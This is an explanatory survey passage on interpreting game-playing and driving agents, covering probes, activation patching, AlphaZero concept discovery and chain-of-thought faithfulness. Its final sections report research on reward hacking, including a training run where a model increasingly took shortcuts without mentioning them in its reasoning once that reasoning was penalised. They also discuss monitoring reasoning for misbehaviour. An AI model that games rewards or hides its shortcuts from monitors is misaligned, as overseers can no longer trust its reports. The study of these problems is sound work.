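Another way to show what is at stake is to let people watch the moments when a decision matters most. HIGHLIGHTS, a program that Amir and Amir (2018) introduced in *HIGHLIGHTS*, picks them out using the gap between the best and worst actions:

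I(s) = max<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a) − min<sub>a</sub> Q(s, a)

This is the weight VIPER uses to choose its training examples, as long as the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value. HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 games and keeps the five most important moments, along with some of what happened before and after each one. A variant avoids near-identical clips in the summary by comparing each new moment with the most similar one already kept.

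Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Ms. Pac-Man agents of different strength. They showed 40 people clips of two agents at a time and paid them a bonus for picking the better one. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the more varied clips helped people even more in comparing the two agents that were hardest to tell apart. People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. For one pair of agents, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more certain.

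The clips can mislead viewers about an agent's policy, even though they give an impression of its skill. At the robot's fork, the gap between the routes is 6 points when the sign reads 1, 4 points when it reads 0, and nothing at 0.4. If all readings are equally common, the five most important trips out of 50 will almost certainly have readings above 0.8. The robot takes the long route on all of them, so a viewer could easily conclude that it always does. The variant might include a trip along the short route, but neither version searches for the reading at which the robot switches.

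HIGHLIGHTS also relies on the agent's own value estimates. If a weak agent doesn't recognise a dangerous moment, the summary may leave it out. The clips also show what the agent did but not why, so the viewer has to supply a reason.

### Explaining one turn of the cube

Most of these methods would do little to explain why DeepCubeA turned the front face. Changing the colour of a single sticker gives a cube that cannot exist, so a saliency map would be based on the network's response to impossible inputs. Every turn has a reward of −1, so the reward has only one part, and a forecast of future rewards would be a row of −1s that ends when the cube is solved. HIGHLIGHTS could not find a decisive moment either, because a quarter turn always changes the true distance to the solved cube by exactly 1, up or down. With exact values, the best turn would therefore beat the worst by 2 points in almost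 every configuration.

A useful explanation of a move would name an intermediate goal, such as moving a corner out of the way so that an edge piece can go in. The methods in this section describe what influenced a choice, and they can mention such a goal only if someone has already listed it among the rewards, concepts or causes. To find out whether the network has goals of its own, researchers have to look inside it.

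## Finding concepts and plans inside the network

A neural network works in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, its *activations*, and passes them on. If DeepCubeA's network had intermediate goals, its activations would have to contain some information about them. Researchers usually look for such information by training a second, much simpler model on the activations.

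### What a linear probe detects

The simplest such model is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations in one layer, w is the probe's list of weights, and b is a constant. Researchers choose a concept they can already measure, such as how many pawns White is ahead. They record the activations for thousands of chess positions and, without changing the network, fit w and b so that the probe's output, g(z), is as close as possible to the concept's measured value. Then they test the probe on new positions. If its predictions are accurate, the concept corresponds to a direction in the activations.

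Robot A's network computes the value of each route. Suppose one of its activations, z, holds the value of the short route, 16 − 10p. The probe 1.6 − 0.1z then recovers p, the number on the sign, exactly. But a probe can also recover a value that the network never computes. Robot B only checks whether the sign reads less than 0.4, so its network holds p but never computes the value of a route. A probe could still read the value of the short route from robot B without error, because the probe itself can multiply p by −10 and add 16.

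To guard against this, researchers train the same probe on the raw input. In the robot example, the probe would do just as well on the raw input, so researchers can't learn anything about either network from its success. Probing is more informative for concepts that can't be computed by adding up the input, such as whether a chess player can capture the opponent's queen.

Even then, a network may compute something and not use it. Suppose robot A's network stored the value of the short route twice, and no later layer used the second copy. A probe would find both copies, and only an intervention could show which one affects the robot's choice. With the sign at 0.2, overwriting the first copy's 14 with a 9 would send the robot down the long route, while overwriting the second would change nothing.

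### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network rates the possible moves and predicts the result, and a search program uses these estimates to explore lines of play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed the network without the search. They took some concepts from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote another 116 themselves. The concepts ranged from having both bishops to king safety. The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, at each layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games.

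Many of the probes did poorly on the raw input and on an untrained network, but well on the trained one. Their accuracy typically rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Within the trained network, accuracy rose over the first ten or so layers and then levelled off. AlphaZero's network had therefore learned to represent many concepts that human players use, without being taught them.

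One of the researchers, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. The version from training step 16,000 lost all 100 games to the one from step 32,000, and Kramnik thought this was because it misjudged the value of the pieces. His explanation agrees with a simple formula the researchers fitted to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from Stockfish's concepts, in which the value of the pieces became important early in training and king safety only later.

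McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows correlation, not causation. One concept they tested was "imbalance", a score that Stockfish calculates from the combination of pieces on the board. Probes could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and it contributed almost nothing to the formula for AlphaZero's evaluation. Someone who had probed only the early layers might have concluded that AlphaZero's evaluation depends on imbalance.

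The deeper layers are harder to interpret. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. Linear probes could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from the deeper ones with only 50–65%. The researchers describe the deeper representations as "alien". They may be, but the network could also have stored the same concepts in a form that a linear probe can't read, or already used them and not kept them.

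McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 of these where the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, Black was about to lose its queen in an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's score leaves out such captures because its search handles them separately. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to account for them itself, which would mean it looks at least a little way ahead.

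### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested directly whether the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, considers future moves or only recognises patterns in the current position. They removed the program's search and kept only the network, which has 109 million weights and 15 layers. It still plays very well, with a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess. Leela's makers trained this version to imitate the results of an earlier Leela's search, so it learned from rewards only indirectly.

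In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should matter to its choice of the knight move, even though nothing happens on h4 until two moves later. (Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook makes the third.)

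They tested this with a technique called *activation patching*:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Change one small detail of the position, such as a single piece, so that Leela prefers a different move but a weaker network hardly reacts. Run Leela on this version and save its activations.
3. Run Leela on the original puzzle again, but overwrite the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
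4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

Overwriting the square of the third move in layer 10 had an effect equivalent on average to a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares of the first move, the third move and the changed detail, overwriting the most influential square in each puzzle had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to only 37%.

They also found a route the information takes. An *attention head* is a part of the network that moves information between squares, and one head often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Cutting that one connection had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads carry information between squares along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook.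 When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Blocking the heads for the relevant piece in this way had a comparable effect in 60% of the puzzles they tested.

Finally, a probe that was given the first move predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that the network uses future moves to choose the current one. The probe result alone would show only that the network contains information about the third move.

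The evidence comes from a special set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. Many involve sacrifices. In 83% of the 22,500, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The study also followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it couldn't show whether Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it handles information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position.

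Leela can also find the correct move by looking ahead and then play a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move keeps only a residual probability, and concludes that learned preferences override the look-ahead. So even when Leela's activations represent a checkmate, that may not explain the move it played.

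### Plans in a box-pushing game

Researchers have got further with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network that plays Sokoban very well. It learns from rewards, without a built-in search program or model of the game. It carries activations over from one step to the next, and the versions described here run three rounds of computation before every move. DRC solves more puzzles if it has to wait before its first move, as if it were using the time to plan.

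Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan by training two kinds of probe on the activations for each square of the board. One predicts whether the agent will step onto that square later in the game, and from which direction. The other predicts whether the agent will push a box off it, and which way. Both predicted far better from the activations than from the raw picture of the board.

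The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, usually formed connected paths from the boxes to the targets. The researchers could watch some paths grow forwards from a box and others grow backwards from a target. In one example, the arrows first showed a short route that was blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation.

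To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random weights of similar size.

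| Route changed | Weights | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's | Probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | Probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent therefore acts on what the probes detect. Random changes also succeeded surprisingly often, so the comparison was necessary.

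These experiments show that there is a plan but give less evidence of how the network makes it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of this process for another DRC network. That network's activations form 96 grids, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. In a "box right" channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the agent will push a box there to the right, so people can read this part of the plan without a probe.

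Because the channels are readable, so are many of the weights that connect them. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

- The network marks the first squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
- Some weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it, so that another path can take its place.
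- If two paths would send a box in different directions from the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

They tested this account by changing the network. Erasing the information that the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing it in 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. In a level with two equally good paths, both stayed active when they removed the weights through which one suppresses the other. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

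Taufeeque and colleagues compared the path channels with probes by overwriting activations to make the agent take a different action. For the agent's own movements, this worked 53.2% of the time with the path channels but only 20.7% with a probe. They conclude that the probe had given some of its weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. For box movements, the difference was small, with success rates of 86.3% for the path channels and 82.5% for a probe.

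Taufeeque and colleagues also found no record of length in the path channels. The network extends every path at about the same speed, so a short path usually connects a box to a target first and then suppresses the longer one. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer path. Because the agent loses 0.1 points per step, someone who watched it choose the shorter of two paths would probably say that it had compared their lengths. Like robot B, the network behaves as if it were weighing costs that it doesn't compute when it chooses.

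This is one of the few accounts of a learned policy that comes close to mechanistic faithfulness and is still short enough to understand. The researchers call it a partial reverse-engineering, and they couldn't label 21 of the channels. It also depends on a convenient property of this network, that its activations line up with the squares of the board. The method they uncovered, searching from both ends at once, has long been in textbooks, so Sokoban players would learn little that is new to them, though the work explains a lot about the network.

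### Searching for chess knowledge that people lack

A probe can only find concepts that researchers already have, because they must supply the right answers to train it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) wanted to find chess concepts that people lack, so they started from AlphaZero's own preferences instead.

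AlphaZero's search explores many lines of play from a position. The researchers took the line it preferred and some that it rated worse, and assumed that the preferred line contains more of some unknown concept. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step:

min ‖v‖<sub>1</sub>  such that  v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v · z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>  for all t ≤ T

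Here z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> holds the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> holds those for a rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. The L1 norm, ‖v‖<sub>1</sub>, is the sum of the sizes of all the weights, ignoring their signs. Making it as small as possible tends to set most of the weights to zero, which keeps the concept simple. (A list of nothing but zeros would also satisfy these inequalities, so a working version has to require some positive gap between the two lines.)

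If one activation measured how freely White's pieces can move, and it were higher at every step of the preferred line than in the rejected one, v could consist of a single weight on that activation. Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece, and for these the researchers reversed the inequality. Many vectors could satisfy the inequality by chance for a single pair of lines, so they also used rejected lines that branch off from the preferred one later.

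The search for concepts that AlphaZero had learned late used positions in which two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. This still produced many candidate concepts that were well known or applied to only one position, but two filters removed most of them.

**Teachability.** A concept should help somebody else play. For each candidate, the researchers collected positions in which the same v favours AlphaZero's preferred line, and used them as puzzles. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the puzzles. Selecting pupils in this way eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The pupil trained on some of the puzzles, and the researchers tested it on the rest. It learned more from training on puzzles than from training on random positions in AlphaZero's games. In the researchers' examples, a short course of puzzles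 achieved what would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. However, training on puzzles also improved the pupil's choices in random positions more than training on random positions did, so some of what it learned was probably general.

**Novelty.** The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and as many from grandmasters' games. From each set of activations they extracted basic patterns, u<sub>i</sub>, and tried to rebuild v by adding up k of them:

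novelty = min<sub>β</sub> ‖v − Σ<sub>i</sub> β<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub><sup>human</sup>‖² − min<sub>γ</sub> ‖v − Σ<sub>i</sub> γ<sub>i</sub>u<sub>i</sub><sup>AZ</sup>‖²

The first term is the error left by the best mixture of human patterns, and the second is the error left by the best mixture of AlphaZero's patterns. A positive score means AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

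The novelty score is objective, but it measures what appears in games, not what players know. An idea that grandmasters already understand could be scored as new because they rarely get the chance to use it, or because they avoid it as too risky against a human opponent.

### Qc1 and Bg5

In one of the paper's examples, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king. Most players would continue the attack with Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, which moves the queen to White's back row and begins a slow transfer of the pieces to the other side of the board. The move looks like a mistake because it takes pressure off the black king and gives Black time to prepare, but according to Schut and colleagues it begins the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the whole board, and warn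 that any such label oversimplifies it.

Another example shows more clearly what a player might learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5. Black advances a pawn to h6 to chase it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The detour matters because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that leaves White better if the pawn is on h6 but lost if it isn't.

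This explanation is good because it gives the one detail that matters and what would happen without it. But the researchers wrote it themselves after studying AlphaZero's moves, and used the vector v only to pick out the position. Their second puzzle for the same concept involves a quiet queen move and a pawn sacrifice on the other side of the board, and they concede that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. They also compared the new concept's vector with those of familiar concepts and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links help place the new concept among familiar ones but wouldn't enable anyone to use it.

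### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage:

1. The grandmaster solved a first set of puzzles.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

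The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random. They never named or described a concept, so the players had only the examples to learn from.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The players called the ideas "clever" and "very nice", and said that some moves were "something new" or "not natural". One player still found an idea "hard to spot" after seeing the solution.

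Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and their results support nothing stronger. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero, but that error looks too small. If scores rose on 8 concepts and fell on 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is then less than three standard errors above zero, which is still suggestive but much less certain. Grandmaster 4's result could also easily be due to chance.

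A more serious problem is that the grandmasters' test had no control for practice. The researchers also trained the AI pupil on random positions as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's play in random positions or solved a second set of puzzles without seeing any solutions. The players may simply have got used to the kind of puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions could have prompted the players to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, but they think top players are less prone to this because they look for such moves anyway.

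The scoring makes this harder to rule out, because a puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. In the bishop puzzle, a player who had only learned to distrust the natural move would have been more likely to score. AlphaZero is much stronger than any human, so its move is probably the best one, but choosing it more often in selected puzzles doesn't show that a player has become better at chess. The study didn't test whether the grandmasters used the ideas in games or remembered them later.

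The missing control also makes it unclear what looking inside the network contributed. The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves, much as Go professionals have studied the moves of AI programs, and the vectors determined only which positions they saw. Selecting positions this way could be very useful, since nobody has time to go through millions of them, but showing that would require a comparison with positions selected more simply, such as those where AlphaZero and human players disagree most.

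AlphaZero's output also doesn't explain why its moves are good, and Schut and colleagues' method doesn't describe the concepts in words. World champions can often work out the reasons themselves. One of them explained that the quiet queen move "stops Ne4 and protects f4", meaning that it keeps a black knight off one square and guards another. A weaker player shown the same moves might not understand why the queen went to such an odd square.

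## Agents that explain themselves in words

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had to put its ideas into words themselves. Some agents come with explanations in ordinary language, but the value of an explanation depends on how it is linked to the decision. A separate model can write it afterwards, the agent can be designed to produce it from the same data it uses to choose, or a language model can write out its reasoning before it acts.

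### Reasons written for another agent

*Rationalization* means training a model to give the reasons a person might give for an agent's actions. Researchers record people explaining their own choices while they do a task, and the model learns which words go with which situation and action. Upol Ehsan and colleagues did this for the arcade game Frogger. Their model comments on the agent's play without access to the agent's network.

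Suppose such a model comments on the delivery robot. The sign at the fork reads 0.2, the robot takes the short route, and the model writes, "It's only a little slippery, so I'll save some time." This is roughly true of robot A, which weighs the routes, but only by luck. The model would write the same sentence for robot B, which only checks the sign, or for a robot that chose the short route by tossing a coin.

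This may be good enough for someone who works beside a robot and wants a rough idea of what it is doing. But it is a poor way to learn anything new, because the model would explain even a previously unknown strategy with the kinds of reasons people already give. Language models that explain a separate policy may do the same if they see only its inputs and actions.

### HEX-RL and its knowledge graph

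Mark Riedl, who worked on rationalization with Ehsan, later helped build an agent whose words are more closely linked to its decisions. *Inherently Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Natural Language* (Peng, Riedl and Ammanabrolu, 2021) introduced this agent, HEX-RL, which plays text adventures. In these games, the computer describes a scene and the player types commands. In Zork, for example, the player can climb a tree, find a jewelled egg in a nest and type "take egg".

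HEX-RL keeps its knowledge of the game as a graph of short facts, such as "the tree is in the forest". A language model updates the graph at every step by answering questions like "What am I carrying?" The facts fall into four groups: the attributes of objects, the player's possessions, the objects in the room, and other information such as locations. In simplified form, the network combines them like this:

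v = q + Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub>g<sub>i</sub>

Here g<sub>i</sub> represents the facts in group i, and α<sub>i</sub> holds the *attention weights*, which set how much each of those facts contributes. The term q combines the game's text with the whole graph. The policy uses v to choose a command. To explain the command, the program puts the facts with the largest attention weights into sentence templates. When the agent took the egg, the explanation was that the egg is interactable.

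Unlike a rationalization, the attention weights help produce the decision. But the text and the rest of the graph can also influence the command through q, and a large weight on a fact doesn't show that the agent would have acted differently without it. Deleting "egg is interactable" from the graph and checking whether the agent still takes the egg would test this, but the evaluation did not include such a test.

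Knowing that the egg is interactable also doesn't explain why anyone would want it. Many useful actions in these games earn nothing at first. In Zork, the player should pick up a lamp early on but needs it only much later, in the dark. Peng and colleagues therefore added explanations based on whole games. After training, they recorded hundreds of games and estimated how likely each step was to appear in a game that contained some other step. Every game with "open egg" also had "take egg", so opening the egg became a candidate reason for taking it. They then used a language model trained on transcripts of human play to keep the candidates that a human player would be likely to choose. Finally, they kept only those that shared an object or a place with the step being explained, or that mattered for the score.

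This shows what taking the egg makes possible, which is often what a player wants to know, but not whether the network took the egg for that reason. The filter based on human play even brings the method closer to rationalization again, because it selects reasons that sound like something a person would do.

### What people rated

Peng and colleagues asked 40 people, most of whom did not know the games, to compare HEX-RL's explanations of single actions with those of a simpler agent. The simpler agent's explanations consisted of words lifted from the game's text. For each pair, people chose the explanation that:

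- made them more confident that the agent had made the right choice,
- expressed more human-like thinking,
- made them understand why the agent made the choice.

HEX-RL did best on all three, but the comparison was weak, since even people who preferred the lifted words called them "often incoherent". In another study, people read a whole game and rated statements from 1 to 5. Explanations based on whole games scored about the same as those for single actions, except that they made it significantly easier to see how the actions served the goal.

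All of these results record people's impressions of the explanations. The studies did not measure simulatability, since nobody had to predict the agent's next command, and they did not compare the explanations with what the network computed. A high score on the confidence question does not necessarily indicate a good explanation, since a good explanation of a bad move should make people *less* confident in the move. Answers to the three questions correlated strongly, which suggests that people were largely giving one overall impression.

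The explanations reduced performance only slightly. HEX-RL earned an average of 28.2% of the available points across nine games, compared with 30.8% for the best of the other agents. But in Zork it scored only about 30 points out of 350, so the explanations described an agent that played poorly.

### Reasoning before acting

A *chain of thought* is the text a language model writes while working towards an answer or action. At the fork, a robot controlled by a language model might write: "The sign reads 0.7. The penalty for a slip is 10 points, so I would lose 7 on average, and the short route saves only 4. I'll take the long one."

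An agent's explanation in words could be the most readable account of a policy yet. It needs no probe, template or list of concepts, and it can name an intermediate goal that nobody thought to list. The text can also be part of the calculation. A language model produces one word (or piece of a word) at a time, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. If a problem takes more steps than the network can do in one pass, the text works like scratch paper, and later steps depend on what was written in earlier ones.

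Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call reasoning in words a unique opportunity for AI safety because people can check it for an intention to misbehave. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

The text need not be the cause of the action, though. If o is what the model observes, z is the text it writes and a is its action, then

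π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) · π(a | z, o)

The model first writes z, then chooses a using both z and o, so the robot can still read the sign directly when it picks its route. It could choose the long route just because 0.7 is a high number, and the arithmetic would not affect its choice.

Reinforcement learning doesn't remove this possibility. In the usual set-up, the model writes its reasoning and acts many times, and training makes everything it wrote in the successful attempts more likely, reinforcing sentences that contributed nothing as much as those that helped. Foutter and colleagues, whose study of driving systems defined mechanistic faithfulness, therefore separate *functional* reasoning, which improves performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action.

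### Does the car do what the text says?

Foutter and colleagues define a faithful driving system as one in which the last factor doesn't depend on o. The system describes the scene, justifies a manoeuvre, names a decision such as "turn right", and plans its path from that decision alone. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because a car can't follow the words "change lanes" without seeing where the lanes are. But it shows clearly what it means for an action to be based on the stated reasoning.

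They first looked at Alpamayo, a family of driving models, before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator compared the two versions' reasoning on 200 scenes. After reinforcement learning, the model often planned better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse, so better driving did not imply better explanations.

The researchers then trained a second model, Pinocchio, to check five links between the camera image, the text and the planned path. They rewarded their own driving model for passing these checks. The table shows how often each link held on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, which the training data did not cover.

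| Link | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for accurate paths | Also rewarded for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| The justification fits the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| The decision fits the justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| The path fits the decision | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| The path fits the justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
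| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

From the start, the agent's written decision almost always followed from its written justification. Most mismatches were between the scene and the agent's description of it, or between the written decision and the steering. Someone who read only the text would have found it far more convincing than it deserved.

Rewarding consistency helped, and it made the planned paths only about 4% less accurate. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Google's Gemini model both scored the results and supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio. In a check on 100 examples, Gemini's judgments matched the majority of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the link.

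A harder test used 66 scenes into which the researchers had painted hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists. A model passed if both its reasoning and its path responded properly to the hazard. The model rewarded for consistency passed in 7.6% of scenes and Alpamayo in 4.6%. That is about five scenes against three, although the paper describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement. In one failure, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

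Failures like this prove that the text did not determine the path. Because the two can match without the text determining the path, researchers also have to change the text and see whether the path changes.

### Deciding when to speak

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studies an assistant that listens to a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. It should speak only about 13% of the time, for example to correct a mistake that everyone has accepted. Mendi and Bent used Qwen3-8B, an open language model that can answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning.

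Asking the model for a chain of thought changed its policy. It spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, down from 98.9% without a chain of thought, but it missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken, up from 2.6%. Someone who turned on the reasoning to find out why the assistant kept interrupting would therefore be reading about a different policy. Training the model to answer directly produced the best decisions, but the model then gave no reasoning to read.

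To find out when the model reached its decision, Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict the decision from the model's activations. On a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, a probe scored 0.66 before the reasoning began, hardly better than the 0.63 scored by a simple program that used the words of the conversation. The probe's score stayed near that level for three-quarters of the reasoning and reached 0.98 at the end. This suggests that the reasoning was not just a justification for an earlier decision. On longer, more realistic conversations, however, the probes detected some sign of the decision before the reasoning started.

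Probes can't show whether the model used what it wrote, so Mendi and Bent also altered the text. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while a control that replaced all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Disturbing the text in any way pushes the model back towards speaking all the time, so the content's own influence is better measured by the gap between the two figures. That gap, 12.6 percentage points, is how much half of the real reasoning helped to preserve the original decisions, which is a real but modest effect.

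They then tried to increase it by training with the reward

r = 1[correct] × (1 + 0.3 · dep)

A wrong decision earns 0 and a correct one earns 1. The term dep equals 1 if cutting the model's reasoning short would have changed the decision, which raises the reward to 1.3. The idea is to pay the model for depending on its reasoning. Mendi and Bent trained three models with this bonus and three without, and measured the gap again:

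| Training | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Reward for correct decisions only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Bonus for dependence | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

None of the models trained with the bonus depended on the content of its reasoning more than the original model did. On average, they depended on it slightly more than the models trained without the bonus, but the results vary so much from run to run that three runs of each kind are too few to show whether the bonus had any effect.

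The control experiment shows why the bonus was a poor target. Suppose the model correctly stays silent, but speaks when its text is cut off. Removing the text was enough to change its decision, so the model earns the bonus for needing to write something, whatever the text said.

The stated reasons did sound more accurate with the bonus. The share that named the right kind of problem in the conversation, such as a factual mistake or an undefined term, rose from 37.8% in the original model to 47.4%. Even this improvement is uncertain, because two human annotators who sorted the reasons into the same categories agreed with each other only 38.3% of the time.

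Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, had more success with a different reward. They rewarded text that reduces a reader's uncertainty about the model's output. This made the text and the output more consistent, including in models whose reasoning had become less informative after earlier training. That would make it easier to predict a model's output by reading its reasoning. But text can be informative without affecting the output, just as the warning lamp beside the fork perfectly indicates the robot's route but has no effect on the robot.

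### When a penalty falls on the reasoning

Training can also accidentally make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. A *reward hack* is a way to score well without doing the task properly, such as a program memorising the answers to its tests.

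A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

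In a comparable run where the reasoning no longer affected the grade, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, and even at the end the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts. But anyone judging the training by the reasoning alone would have thought the model was becoming more honest. Google cites this result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

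Training can affect an agent's written reasoning even when the grader sees only the answer. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that the same network writes both, so training that changes one can also change the other. The paper itself studies another cause, rewards that fail to capture what the designers wanted.

### Reasoning that is never written down

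Over time, models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought. Models did better when the model they were built on had lower *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Some changes to the network's design also improved performance without a chain of thought. In the forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading laboratories to publish their own figures.

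The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that the model needs to write out the steps to reach its answer. This argument weakens as models improve, because they can do longer calculations in a single pass through the network. Multiplying 10 by 0.7 at the fork is already easy enough to do that way.

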